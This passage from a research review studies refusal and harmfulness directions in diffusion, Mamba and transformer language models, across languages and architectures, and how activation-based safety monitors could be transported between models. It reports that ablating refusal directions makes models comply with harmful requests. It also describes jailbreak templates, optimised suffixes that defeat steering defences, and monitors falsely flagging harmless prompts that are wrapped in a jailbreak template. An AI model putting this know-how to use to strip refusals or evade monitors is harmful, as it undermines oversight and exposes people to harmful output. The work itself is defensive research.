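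LLaDA's way of generating text may explain this, because tokens kept at an early step become context for all later steps. If "sorry" and "cannot" are already among them, removing the direction afterwards leaves those words in place, and the rest of the reply has to fit them. The early steps would then shape the reply as the first few words do in a left-to-right model, although the tokens kept need not be at the beginning.

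The timing result also limits what the experiment shows about whether the direction stays constant across steps. If the early steps account for most of the effect, the direction needs to be accurate mainly while the reply is still almost entirely masked, which is also when the prompt's activations are likely to be closest to those from the prompt-only pass.

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Why Jailbreaks Succeed in Diffusion Language Models*, found independent evidence that the model leans towards refusal before it writes anything. They gave each model a prompt and a fully masked reply, then compared the probabilities of two lists of words:

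$$R_0 = \frac{\sum_i P_{\text{refuse},i}}{\sum_i P_{\text{comply},i}}$$

$P_{\text{refuse},i}$ is the total probability of words such as "sorry" and "cannot" at masked position $i$, and $P_{\text{comply},i}$ is the total for words such as "sure" and "here". The ratio of refusal to compliance probability was 5 to 11 times higher for plain harmful requests than for benign ones. It separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.86 in LLaDA-8B and LLaDA-1.5, and 0.90 in Dream-7B, another diffusion model. More than half of the benign requests came from XSTest, whose safe prompts sound dangerous, which made the test harder than one using only everyday requests.

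$R_0$ closely resembles the refusal score that Arditi and colleagues used to select directions in causal transformers, so the result concerns refusal more than harmfulness. $R_0$ also depends on the word list. In tests with other lists, Bach and colleagues reached an AUROC of 0.95 with five well-chosen tokens, but only 0.80 with synonyms that missed the words the model tends to produce.

Zhao and colleagues' inversion test would be easy to adapt to LLaDA by asking the model to fill a single masked token with "Certainly" if a request is harmful and "No" if it is not. If removing the direction changed the answer for harmful requests from "Certainly" to "No", the direction would probably represent a judgement of harm. If the answer stayed the same but ordinary refusals disappeared, the direction would be closer to representing refusal.

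### English and Chinese

LLaDA's pretraining text was mostly English, Chinese and code, so Shnaidman and colleagues tested whether its refusal direction depends on the language of the prompt. They translated the prompts with a separate model and estimated a direction in each language. With no direction removed, LLaDA's safety score was at least 99% in both languages. Removing the English direction lowered the score on Chinese requests to 31%, and removing the Chinese direction lowered the score on English requests to 9%.

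The Chinese direction made English replies slightly less safe (9%) than the English direction did (16%), though with 100 requests the difference could be due to chance. The best directions came from similar token positions and layers in both languages. For Chinese prompts, the most effective candidates were around one template token after the request, in layers 18 to 24.

These results make it unlikely that the direction represents particular English words. It could still represent other differences between the two sets of prompts, such as their topics, which translation keeps, or their punctuation, which translation may keep. Chang and colleagues showed how much final punctuation can matter when harmful prompts come from AdvBench and harmless ones from Alpaca, and Shnaidman and colleagues used both datasets.

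Transfer between languages also needs no map, because English and Chinese prompts pass through the same weights and their activations share one coordinate system. Two separately trained models do not share one, which undermines the comparison with Llama-3.

### The failed copy into Llama-3

Shnaidman and colleagues took the best direction from LLaDA-8B-Instruct and ablated it in Llama-3-8B-Instruct at all layers and token positions. They report no measurable change in either score but don't give the figures. They infer from this that the direction is specific to masked diffusion models and is not a "model-agnostic refusal or safety axis".

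As in the rotated-space example, two models can represent a feature identically and still have perpendicular directions for it. The ablation formula shows how little a direct copy could then do. Suppose that LLaDA and Llama-3 share a refusal feature perfectly, but that one model's space is a random rotation of the other's. The typical cosine between the copied direction and Llama-3's own is then about 1/64. Ablating a direction with cosine $c$ removes a fraction $c^2$ of the component along the native direction, which here is

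$$\left(\tfrac{1}{64}\right)^2 = \tfrac{1}{4096} \approx 0.02\%$$

If the models shared a refusal representation, Llama-3 would still keep 99.98% of its refusal signal and continue to refuse. The expected result would be almost the same if they shared nothing, so the experiment cannot distinguish between the two hypotheses.

This problem arose in practice among the twelve small transformers that Chang and colleagues compared. The models had the same architecture and pretraining data, but a direction from one pretraining run had almost no effect on a model from another unless it was rotated first. Differences in architecture cannot explain that failure, so a similar failure between LLaDA and Llama-3 would not by itself show that representations of refusal depend on architecture.

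A fair test would fit a map between the activations of LLaDA and Llama-3, preferably on harmless text. Bosco and Srinivasan did not include a diffusion model among their targets. Choosing which tokens to pair is harder with a diffusion model. Halfway through a request, Llama's activation can reflect only the first half, while LLaDA's can reflect the whole request, so a map from Llama to LLaDA fitted on such tokens would have to predict information that its input lacks.

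Both models have processed the whole request at its last token and at the template tokens that follow. LLaDA's template closely follows Llama-3's layout, so those tokens are easy to pair. But the rotations that Chang and colleagues fitted depended heavily on template tokens in some models, so a convincing result would have to hold with and without those tokens. It would also help to record LLaDA's activations with a masked reply attached, since LLaDA processes the prompt that way when generating a reply.

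Other tests don't need a map. Chang and colleagues' score-matching experiment needs only a working refusal direction in each model, which LLaDA and Llama-3 both have. Researchers could also match individual features by their activity on the same texts, as others did with Pythia and Mamba. Some of the tools for this already exist. In *DLM-Scope*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B, and on a left-to-right baseline for each, Llama-3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B respectively. All four sets used the same text collection and had about 16,000 features per layer, and the layers matched within each pair.

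*DLM-Scope* compares how well these autoencoders rebuild activations and how well their features steer each model. In the deepest layer tested, steering Dream scored up to 0.38 on a measure that combines the strength of the intended concept with fluency, compared with −0.02 for Qwen2.5. This supports the finding that ordinary directions can control a diffusion model throughout denoising, but it does not show that the two models have the same features. To test this for refusal, researchers would also need text with enough harmful requests to activate the relevant features in both models.

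### Inherited weights

Copying a direction between models without a map is a useful test of shared ancestry. In Chang and colleagues' experiment, directions transferred between models derived from the same pretraining run with no map and no loss of effect. Many diffusion models are similarly related to a left-to-right model, because their developers started from its weights instead of random ones.

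In *A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs*, Goel, Garrepalli and colleagues (2026) compared LLaDA, a diffusion model trained from scratch, with Dream-7B, which was initialized from Qwen2.5 and then trained with diffusion. They measured the cosine similarity between each token's activations before and after every layer, which is high when the layer changes them little. In LLaDA, the similarity stayed above 0.95 for roughly the first 13 layers. Dream-7B had no such plateau, and its values stayed close to Qwen2.5's throughout the network.

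Goel and colleagues then skipped layers to see which models could do without them. With six layers skipped, LLaDA kept 94% of its score on school mathematics problems, while Qwen2.5 kept 6% and the chat version of Dream kept 4%. Although LLaDA and Dream are both called diffusion models, in these tests Dream behaved more like the left-to-right model it came from.

The layer profiles are only indirect evidence about shared directions, because two unrelated models could change their activations by similar amounts at similar depths while representing different things. The shared starting weights are a stronger reason to expect that Dream kept some of Qwen2.5's coordinate system. A direct test would copy Qwen2.5's refusal direction into Dream without first mapping it between the models' activation spaces. If this worked, it would show that the direction had survived diffusion training, but not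 that a diffusion model trained from scratch would learn the same direction.

Peng, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Retrain—Align*, preserved the original coordinates deliberately. They converted Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters into diffusion models, changing the attention from one-way to two-way. During training, the original model processed the complete text and the new model processed a masked copy. An extra term in the loss penalised differences between their activations at every layer:

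$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{diffusion}} + \lambda\,\big(1 - \cos(h_{\text{new}}, h_{\text{original}})\big)$$

The second term is an average over layers and token positions, and $\lambda$ was 10. With this term, a model with 1.7 billion parameters solved 40.5% of programming problems within ten attempts, compared with 31.1% without it.

They suggest that representations of language are universal regardless of the order in which a model writes. The experiment supports only the narrower claim that a diffusion model can work well with activations close to those of a left-to-right model, and benefits from keeping them. Since the loss rewarded this similarity, the result does not show that a diffusion model trained from scratch would develop it. The training data were also mainly code, so the result does not show whether Qwen3's refusals survive the conversion.

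LLaDA-8B is especially valuable for comparisons with Llama because Goel and colleagues knew of no other openly available diffusion model trained from scratch at a comparable scale. Despite its name, the much larger LLaDA2.0 was not trained from scratch. Bie and colleagues built it by converting left-to-right models.

### A two-by-two comparison

Even a successful map between LLaDA and Llama-3 would leave the effect of the training objective uncertain, because the two models also differ in their data and chat training. A cleaner design would be to train four models with the same text, tokenizer and safety examples, one for each combination of architecture (attention or a recurrent state) and objective (next-token prediction or masked diffusion).

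Researchers could then carry a refusal direction from the next-token transformer into each of the others, and into a second next-token transformer trained from a different random start. The second transformer is important because it shows how much transfer to expect when neither design choice changes. The figures below are invented, with 1 meaning that the transported direction works as well as the target's own:

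| Token mixing in the target | Next-token prediction | Masked diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.90 (different random start) | 0.60 |
| Recurrent state | 0.85 | 0.55 |

Here, replacing attention lowers the value by 0.05, and changing the objective lowers it by 0.30. Making both changes lowers it by 0.35, the sum of the two, so neither change makes the other's effect worse. If the last cell were 0.20 instead, the combined drop would be 0.35 larger than the sum of the separate drops.

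Parts of the square already exist. *Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) covers the top row with two transformers trained on identical data with the same budget. It compares their training speed and the variety of their text, but not their safety. DiffuMamba and the matching transformer that Singh and colleagues trained cover the right-hand column, and Pythia and Mamba are a matched pair for the left-hand column. But these pairs come from different projects with different data, so their results cannot be combined directly.

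DiffuMamba differs from the transformer in its column in more than its lack of attention. Singh and colleagues halved the expansion of the MLPs in the Mamba and hybrid versions to compensate for the extra parameters in two-way Mamba layers, but the pure Mamba version still had 1.3 times as many parameters as the transformer. A difference in how well refusal transfers could come from the smaller MLPs instead of the missing attention.

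None of the DiffuMamba models has learned to refuse, but they are not necessarily too small to learn. Chang and colleagues trained transformers with only 1 billion parameters on publicly available safety data, and these models then refused about three-quarters of plain harmful requests. Similar training could give all four models a refusal direction to compare, although the diffusion models would need a version suited to their objective.

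The four-model square would still confound the training objective with processing direction, because DiffuMamba and LLaDA process text in both directions while next-token models process it only forwards. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) found that three causal models had higher CKA with one another than with the encoder of FLAN-T5, which is bidirectional but not a diffusion model. This hints that direction matters by itself, but neighbour overlap did not separate FLAN-T5 from the causal models, and FLAN-T5 differs from them in more than direction. A fifth model that processes the prompt in both directions but generates its reply from left to right would help to separate the effect of direction from that of the diffusion objective.

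## Whether training data or architecture produces the resemblance

Even if a fair test found the same refusal direction in Llama, Falcon Mamba and LLaDA, the result would not explain why they share it. The three models may have learned from much of the same web text, and their developers may have used similar examples to teach them to refuse. If shared data is the cause, a model trained on different data could lack the direction whatever its architecture.

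### Four explanations

A resemblance between models that don't inherit another model's weights could have four main causes. The models' pretraining text may describe harm in similar ways. Their safety training may overlap, because developers use the same public collections of refusals or have one strong model write training replies for several others. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026), for example, used GPT-4.1 to write some of the reasoning in its post-training data. Researchers may also create the resemblance by using the same test prompts in every model, since a direction can pick up quirks of the prompts such as final punctuation. Finally, any capable language model might arrive at the same structure, as the Platonic Representation Hypothesis predicts.

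Changing one ingredient at a time would separate these explanations, because any two rows of this table differ in at least one column:

| Cause of the resemblance | With different pretraining text | With different safety data and teachers | With different test prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar pretraining text | Weakens | Survives | Survives |
| Similar safety training | Survives | Weakens | Survives |
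| Same test prompts | Survives | Survives | Weakens |
| Structure any capable model finds | Survives | Survives | Survives |

*RAS* (2026) provides some evidence against the test-prompt explanation. It compares refusal directions built from five prompt sets and finds an average cosine similarity of 0.94, so a direction doesn't depend much on which set is used. But harmful prompts from any source may share wording that harmless ones lack, so all five sets could have the same flaw. A stricter test would estimate the direction from one prompt set in Llama and from an unrelated one in Falcon Mamba.

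Other studies kept the pretraining text the same and changed the architecture. Pythia and Mamba were both trained on The Pile, and Wang and colleagues found that features matched almost as well between the two models as between two Pythia runs. More than 60% of Pythia's features had about as good a match in Mamba as in the retrained Pythia. Nagaraj (2026) also found no systematic divergence between small Pythia and Mamba models in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, but calls this evidence preliminary. Replacing attention evidently changes little in what the models represent when the text stays the same. But neither study varied the text, so the similarity could come from The Pile or from structure that any text would produce.

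Merrill and colleagues list Qwen 3.5 among the models that mix attention with recurrent layers. If that includes the 9B version, one of the safety vectors that Poppi and colleagues transferred to image generators came from a hybrid model, and the transfer used maps fitted only on harmless text. That would be good evidence that a safety signal can transfer between architectures, although shared training data could still be the cause.

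Public information about the training data of the models at the centre of the debate is too coarse to show whether data or architecture produces the resemblance. Merrill and colleagues put Falcon Mamba's training at about 6 trillion tokens, and LLaDA's text was mostly English, Chinese and code. These descriptions don't show how many documents the models share with each other or with Llama. Safety training can be even harder to trace. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) reports that one official chat model, Mistral 7B v0.3, complied with about 70% of clearly harmful requests, and that outsiders cannot explain why because its developers have not disclosed the alignment data. Bosco and Srinivasan conclude that every architecture learns the same refusal function, but they do not list shared training data among their study's limitations.

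### Harm before refusal

Harmfulness and refusal representations may have different origins. Pretraining alone seems to be enough to produce a readable harm signal, since Bosco and Srinivasan's probes detected harmfulness in five Mamba models that had no chat training. The probes worked at sizes from 130 million to 7 billion parameters. A classifier that used only surface features stayed near chance.

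Codestral Mamba, a code model with little safety training, has a strong harmfulness signal but rarely refuses. A harm probe reached an AUROC above 0.95 in 61 of its 64 layers, and a detector built on this signal flagged every jailbroken harmful prompt that Bosco and Srinivasan tried. Adding the model's difference-in-means direction had no effect at low strength, and at higher strength it made the output incoherent before any refusal appeared.

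Bosco and Srinivasan attribute Codestral's result to its training rather than its architecture. This seems right, since Falcon Mamba and Falcon3-Mamba can both be steered to refuse. Codestral mostly behaves the same way on harmful and harmless prompts, so the difference between their mean activations should carry a lot of information about harmfulness and little about refusal. In the chat models that Zhao and colleagues studied, adding the harmfulness direction was enough to cause refusals. Codestral may represent harmfulness without having learned to connect it to refusal.

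Transformers provide similar evidence. Arditi and colleagues measured chat models' refusal directions in the corresponding base models. The base models' activations had high cosine similarity with these directions on harmful prompts and low similarity on harmless ones, much as in the chat models. The comparison needed no map between the models' activation spaces because a chat model starts from its base model's weights. Arditi and colleagues infer that safety training repurposes an existing representation. However, their directions mix harmfulness with refusal, so the part already present in base models could be harmfulness alone.

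They also state that base models do not refuse harmful requests, but other work contradicts this. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) cites an earlier finding that base models refuse some harmful instructions, often enough for researchers to extract a refusal direction. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) shows that the first few tokens of the reply can determine whether a base model refuses. When an Olmo base model's reply opened with "I" and "sorry", the model refused safe and unsafe requests alike, including one about stopping a Python process. When the reply opened with a blank line and "Okay", the model refused more selectively, as Olmo's chat versions do, and gave harmful replies to 0.2% of unsafe requests. With "Okay" but no blank line, it gave harmful replies to 42.4%.

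Some ability to refuse selectively can therefore exist before safety training. It might come from examples of refusal in the pretraining text, and two projects have deliberately added such material. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes turning harmful web pages into dialogues in which an assistant refuses and explains why. In *Beyond Safe Data* (2026), 9.89% of attacks succeeded against a base model trained on ordinary data, compared with 2.92% and 1.01% against two versions whose pretraining included reflections on safety, before any fine-tuning.

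Ordinary text is probably enough for a model to learn to represent harm, but learning to refuse seems to depend on examples of refusal, whether those appear in pretraining or chat training. If so, models with very different safety training could still share a representation of harm, and a shared refusal direction would be more likely among models that learned from similar refusals.

### One model, many languages

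Comparing languages within one chat model is a natural experiment on training data. The model uses the same weights for German and Yoruba, so the architecture is constant, but it has learned from much less Yoruba. In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) translated Arditi and colleagues' English prompts into 13 other languages. For each language, they discarded harmful prompts that the model did not lean towards refusing, then estimated a refusal direction in the usual way and tested it on another 572 harmful prompts. They translated replies into English where necessary and used the WildGuard classifier to identify refusals.

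Without intervention, Llama-3.1 8B complied with 1.9% of harmful requests in English, 3.5% in German, 29.2% in Korean and 82.9% in Yoruba. In models from the Yi, Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, ablating the English direction greatly raised compliance in the other languages. Directions estimated from German, Chinese or Thai worked about as well, raising compliance to around 90% or more in nearly every language. In Gemma 2 9B, adding the English direction reduced compliance to 0% in most languages, but only from 58% to 28% in Yoruba.

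Wang and colleagues call the direction universal across "safety-aligned" languages, those in which the model reliably refuses harmful requests. All three of their non-English source languages were in this group. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, repeated the procedure on Qwen2.5 14B with Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, which have much less available text. The model already complied with 24.7% of harmful requests in Belarusian, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik, compared with 4.9% in English.

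These starting points make raw results misleading. After Ivanova ablated the Tajik direction, the model complied with 92.0% of Tajik requests. That looks like a successful transfer until one notices that the rate was 92.0% before. Ivanova therefore measured how much of the remaining room for compliance each ablation used up:

$$\Delta = \frac{c_{\text{post}} - c_{\text{base}}}{1 - c_{\text{base}}}$$

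Here $c_{\text{base}}$ and $c_{\text{post}}$ are the compliance rates before and after ablation. A value of 1 means that every remaining refusal disappeared, 0 means no change, and a negative value means that refusals increased. The table gives compliance after ablation, with $\Delta$ in brackets:

| Source of the direction | English requests | Belarusian | Bashkir | Tajik |
|---|---|---|---|---|
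| English | 99.8% (1.00) | 99.8% (1.00) | 97.7% (0.81) | 99.1% (0.89) |
| Belarusian | 93.2% (0.93) | 95.5% (0.94) | 89.5% (0.13) | 96.5% (0.56) |
| Bashkir | 5.9% (0.01) | 43.9% (0.25) | 72.2% (−1.30) | 84.6% (−0.91) |
| Tajik | 33.2% (0.30) | 71.9% (0.63) | 88.6% (0.06) | 92.0% (0.00) |

The Bashkir and Tajik directions failed on their own languages and on each other's. Ivanova concludes that they do not reliably control refusal in any language tested. That is too strong for the Tajik direction, which raised compliance from 4.9% to 33.2% in English and from 24.7% to 71.9% in Belarusian. The measure is also unstable when compliance is already high. Only 8% of Tajik requests were refused initially, so a change of one percentage point moves $\Delta$ by 0.125.

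The English row shows that ablating the English direction removed most of the few refusals that remained in Bashkir and Tajik, so those refusals do depend on the shared direction. The other two directions seem to have failed because they were estimated from prompts that the model hardly ever refuses. The choice of layer made this worse. Ivanova estimated the English and Bashkir directions at layer 30, where they were almost perpendicular, but the Bashkir signal aligned best with the English direction around layers 35 to 40.

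Adding the English direction lowered compliance from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik. The model can therefore refuse in these languages, but it mostly lacks a clear harm signal to trigger refusal. Ivanova scored how cleanly harmful and harmless prompts form separate clusters, with 1 as the best possible score, and obtained 0.356 for English, 0.169 for Belarusian, 0.065 for Tajik and 0.046 for Bashkir. These results fit the account in which a model learns a harm signal from ordinary text if there is enough of it. Poor comprehension or poor machine translation could also be responsible, and WildGuard's compliance rate counts confused replies as compliance because they are not refusals.

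The language results show that one refusal mechanism can serve many languages, including some with little safety data of their own. They can't show that separately trained models would each develop it, because all the languages share one set of weights, and the direction may have formed once, mainly from English examples. If a direction estimated in a recurrent model fails to control refusal, the cause may be the model's low refusal rate, as with Codestral or with Qwen in Bashkir, rather than its architecture.

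### What changes with a new pretraining run

Chang and colleagues came closest to varying data and random seeds systematically, though only in transformers. Their full set has 150 models, from 25 data collections with three pretraining runs each and two rounds of the same safety training per run. Chang and colleagues collected 20 replies from every model to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts and correlated the models' rates of non-refusal across prompts, with a correction for sampling noise:

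| What the two models share | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 |
| The same data, but different runs | 0.811 |
| Neither | 0.779 |

A new pretraining run lowered agreement by 0.173, and changing the data as well lowered it by only another 0.032. This could mean that models learn similar structure from different text. But the datasets differ partly in how their creators filtered and mixed web pages, so they may overlap heavily. Text that differs more might have a larger effect.

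Some of the agreement also comes from the prompts, because almost all models comply with certain jailbreak templates and refuse certain requests. Chang and colleagues subtracted the average effect of each template and each request on 1,212 prompts that combine 91 templates with 300 requests. The gap in agreement between models from the same run and models from different runs then grew from 0.210 to 0.525. Much of the agreement between separate runs therefore came from how strong the templates were and how blatant the requests were.

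Data had a larger influence on how often a model failed to refuse. The choice of collection accounted for 49% of the variation in that rate, though the confidence interval runs from 12% to 70%. Replacing the safety data in supervised fine-tuning with other public collections left the gap between runs almost unchanged, at 0.178 compared with 0.175. These are measurements of behaviour, and the same behaviour can come from different internal signals, but they still provide a baseline. If a transformer and a Mamba model trained on the same data agreed at 0.80, that would look low next to 0.984, but it would be almost as high as the agreement between two transformers.

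### The missing experiment

No study has yet trained different architectures on the same pretraining data, with the same safety training, over several runs, and compared their harmfulness and refusal directions. Two projects with other aims have built most of the models such a study would need.

*Olmo Hybrid* describes a 7-billion-parameter model that closely follows the Olmo 3 transformer but uses recurrent layers called Gated DeltaNet in three-quarters of its depth. The two models had nearly the same pretraining and identical data for the final instruction and preference training. Merrill and colleagues acknowledge not considering what the change of architecture means for safety. The hybrid's scores dropped sharply under some standard software settings, so in a test of whether refusal representations transfer between the models, a judge could mistake broken text for a loss of refusal. The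 models also differ in some reasoning data and other training details, and each was trained only once, so a failed transfer could come from chance differences between runs.

*Nemotron-H* (2025) describes an 8-billion-parameter transformer and a Mamba hybrid pretrained on identical datasets. After similar post-training, they scored almost the same on tests of conversation and instruction following. The team did not compare how the two models refuse, and its list of released checkpoints includes only hybrid base models, not this pair.

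A full experiment could start small. Two architectures, two pretraining collections and three runs of each combination make 12 base models, which form 66 pairs:

| What the two models share | Number of pairs | What the pairs measure |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture and data | 12 | Chance differences between runs |
| Data only | 18 | The effect of changing architecture |
| Architecture only | 18 | The effect of changing data |
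| Neither | 18 | Both effects together |

The two collections should differ in substance. One could exclude chatbot conversations and other text in which someone refuses a harmful request, to test whether models need such examples to learn refusal. Researchers would first compare harm signals in the base models. They would then safety-train two copies of each base model on refusals written by different teachers, and compare refusal directions in the resulting 24 chat models. They should fit the maps between models on harmless text and compute the source and target directions from different prompts. If models learn harm signals from ordinary text and refusal from examples, harmfulness directions should already transfer between base models in all four groups, while refusal directions should depend more on the safety training.

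Some of the pretrained models already exist at a suitable scale. Merrill and colleagues trained transformers, Mamba-2 models, Gated DeltaNet models and hybrids on identical data, in seven sizes up to 1 billion parameters. The largest are the same size as the transformers that Chang and colleagues taught to refuse. A weaker model might represent harm less clearly whatever its architecture, so the models compared should predict text about equally well. At the largest size, Gated DeltaNet matched the transformer more closely than Mamba-2 did, with an average prediction error of 0.677 bits per byte of text, compared with 0.682 for the transformer and 0.718 for Mamba-2.

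## What sharing means for safety monitors

Some safety monitors now in use read a model's activations as well as its text. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes work behind the probes that Google DeepMind runs on Gemini to catch misuse, such as requests for help with cyberattacks. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system that starts with activation probes, followed by a model-based reviewer and an investigative agent. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) makes a case for Anthropic to invest in such monitors because text-only monitors may miss more as models do more of their thinking without writing it down.

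Each probe works in one model's activation space. A developer who replaces a transformer with a hybrid has to move the old probe or train a new one. A shared harm signal would make it possible to move the old probe, but that might not take less work than training a new one.

### What a developer could keep

| What the developer reuses | What the new model requires | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
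| A harm probe | A fitted map and a new threshold | Both models share a harm signal that the map can carry |
| A direction that strengthens refusal | A fitted map, a choice of layers and a strength | Both models share a signal that controls refusal |
| The procedure and its labelled prompts | One pass over the prompts, then a new fit | The new model has some readable harm signal of its own |

A transported linear probe is as cheap to run as a native one. If $M$ maps the new model's activations into the old model's space, the old probe's score is

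$$w \cdot (Mx) = (M^{\mathsf T}w)\cdot x$$

so the developer computes $M^{\mathsf T}w$ once and uses it like any other probe. Fitting the map costs more, since both models must process the same texts. These texts need no labels.

Training a new probe also takes little work, provided the old training set still exists. "Harmful" describes the prompt, so prompts labelled for a Llama probe can be reused to train a Falcon Mamba probe without new labels. Transporting an existing probe is more useful when the prompts are unavailable. A laboratory might share a probe for bioweapons requests but not the requests themselves. Transport could also help when the labels describe a model's own behaviour, such as whether a reply was deceptive, because the new model would give different replies, which would need new labels.

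Bosco and Srinivasan recommend re-estimating the direction at the write site of each new architecture. This method works even if no two models share a representation.

### The test with few labels

Bosco and Srinivasan also tested whether transport helps when labels are scarce. Llama was the source and Falcon Mamba the target, and both methods used the same $k$ labelled prompts from XSTest. The native method computed a difference in means in Falcon Mamba from these prompts. The transport method used them to fit a ridge map, then carried over a direction estimated in Llama from many more labels. They drew the $k$ prompts from seven categories of harm and tested on the eighth, with 15 draws for each held-out category.

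| Labelled prompts | Transported, AUROC | Native, AUROC | Gain (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.032 (0.008 to 0.057) |
| 8 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.042 (0.011 to 0.073) |
| 16 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.038 (0.019 to 0.058) |
| 32 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.040 (0.006 to 0.073) |
| 64 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.046 (0.013 to 0.080) |

The gain is small but fairly consistent, with transport ahead in seven of the eight categories at both 4 and 64 labels. It looks larger at a fixed threshold. With 64 labels and a 5% false-alarm rate, the transported direction caught 74.2% of harmful prompts and the native one 62.8%. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the figures were 65.7% and 57.9%. On kinds of harm that the labels covered, both methods reached an AUROC of 1.00 with only four labels, so transport gave no advantage.

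Bosco and Srinivasan point out that the budgets match only in labels given to the target, because the transported direction also draws on Llama's many labels. They did not run Llama's labelled prompts through Falcon Mamba as well, but their earlier category test suggests that Falcon Mamba's own probe would then do better than the transported direction. In that test, Falcon Mamba's probe, trained on all the prompts from the other seven categories, averaged 0.95, compared with 0.92 for the transported direction. The comparison is only approximate because that probe came from logistic regression instead of a difference in means.

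The ridge formula suggests where the gain comes from. Rearranging it gives

$$W r_s = X_t\,a, \qquad a = (X_s^{\mathsf T}X_s + \lambda I)^{-1}X_s^{\mathsf T} r_s$$

where $a$ holds one weight for each of the $k$ prompts. The transported direction is therefore a weighted sum of Falcon Mamba's activations on those prompts, and so is the native direction. Only the weights differ. With two harmful and two harmless prompts, the native weights are 0.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −0.5. Llama might supply 0.7, 0.3, −0.2 and −0.8, giving more weight to the clearest cases. In effect, Llama replaces yes-or-no labels with graded ones.

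Bosco and Srinivasan instead attribute the gain to structure that Llama learned from categories missing from the target's labels. That may help explain the gain at four labels, but with 64 labels, few of the seven categories would be missing. If the gain comes from graded labels, a text classifier that rated the same prompts on a scale might help as much without a map.

The test puts transport at a disadvantage in one respect, because it fits the map on only 64 texts. The map needs no labels, so a developer could fit it on thousands of unlabelled texts, much as Poppi and colleagues did with harmless text for image generators.

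This test also left out alternatives to transport. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) recommends prompted probing when labels are scarce and extra computation is available. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used a model's neurons as detectors without any labels. These detectors generally found harmful text better than keyword search did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labels.

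### What each new model still needs

Even two models of the same type can need different settings. In Falcon Mamba, Bosco and Srinivasan chose which layers to steer by how well a probe on each layer's mixer output detected harm. In Falcon3-Mamba, this method led them to early layers where steering destabilised the text, so they ranked layers by step size instead.

The strength needed is just as specific to the model. At the attention output, a strength of 0.5 cut the success rate of prefix injection from 26% to 7% in Llama but had no effect in Mistral. Cutting the rate in Mistral from 97% to 15% took a strength of 2, and at a strength of 3 it rose again to 78%.

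Detectors have a less obvious problem. Bosco and Srinivasan trained probes to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones that sound dangerous, then placed harmless prompts inside a jailbreak template. The table gives the share that each probe wrongly flagged, before and after they added wrapped prompts to the training data:

| Model and site | Trained on plain prompts | Trained on wrapped prompts too |
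|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B, attention output | 100% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B, attention output | 100% | 0% |
| Falcon Mamba, mixer output | 78% | 0% |
| RWKV-6, time-mixing output | 0% | 0% |
| Zamba2, attention output | 100% | 0% |
| Zamba2, Mamba output | 100% | 100% |

The plain probes evidently reacted to the template. A test that wraps only harmful prompts in the template would not reveal this error, because such a probe would score perfectly. RWKV-6's detector did not make this error, but it missed harmful requests inside the DAN persona.

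A transported probe could keep the source model's weakness or acquire the target model's, and measuring AUROC on plain prompts would not detect either problem. The developer therefore needs to test the probe on labelled prompts in the new model, even if transporting it requires no new labels. Better training data in the source model may not help at Zamba2's Mamba output if harmless wrapped prompts are not linearly separable from harmful ones there.

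### Steering against a fixed refusal

Once a detector flags a prompt, the system can steer the model towards refusing, or it can discard the request and return a stock message. Bosco and Srinivasan compared the two in Falcon Mamba with the same detector. Both reduced attack success from 100% to 0%. They differed slightly on harmless prompts from OR-Bench-hard, a collection chosen to provoke needless refusals:

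| Method | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|
| No defence | 32.5% |
| Steering after a flag | 46.3% |
| Fixed refusal after a flag | 47.5% |

The detector wrongly flagged 21% of these harmless prompts, and the steered model refused 94% of the flagged ones. Steering therefore allowed an answer to only about one harmless prompt in 80 that the fixed message would have blocked. The fixed message gives nearly the same result, requires no choice of direction, layers or strength, and still works for long replies, where steering failed. Bosco and Srinivasan accept this and present steering as a way to locate where refusal can be read, not as the preferred defence for deployment.

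Steering can't easily replace the detector either. Without a detector, steering made Falcon Mamba refuse 86% of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, compared with 12% normally. In Mistral, leaving the steering on held attack success at 2.3% even against suffixes optimised to defeat it, but the model refused 69% of harmless prompts. When a detector controlled the steering, the same suffixes succeeded 15.3% of the time, up from 3.7% for suffixes optimised without the defence in place. The detector was the weaker part of the defence, so a shared harm signal is more useful to a defender than a shared refusal direction.

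### From text to images and video

Reusing a direction across types of input poses a similar problem but needs no fitted map. A multimodal model converts an image into activations that its language model can process alongside text. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini, 2026) estimated refusal directions from text prompts and used them on images and videos in the same model. Developers have more harmful text than harmful images to train on, so this would reduce the number of harmful images they need to collect.

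The direction did respond to unsafe images, but safe images scored high on it too. Being an image was enough to move an activation towards refusal. D'Incà and colleagues corrected this by subtracting $\mu$, the mean activation for randomly coloured images with no content. They then steered only if the corrected activation had a positive score:

$$s = \max\big(0,\ (h-\mu)\cdot\hat{r}\big)\,\hat{r}, \qquad h' = h + \frac{d}{\lVert s\rVert + \epsilon}\,s$$

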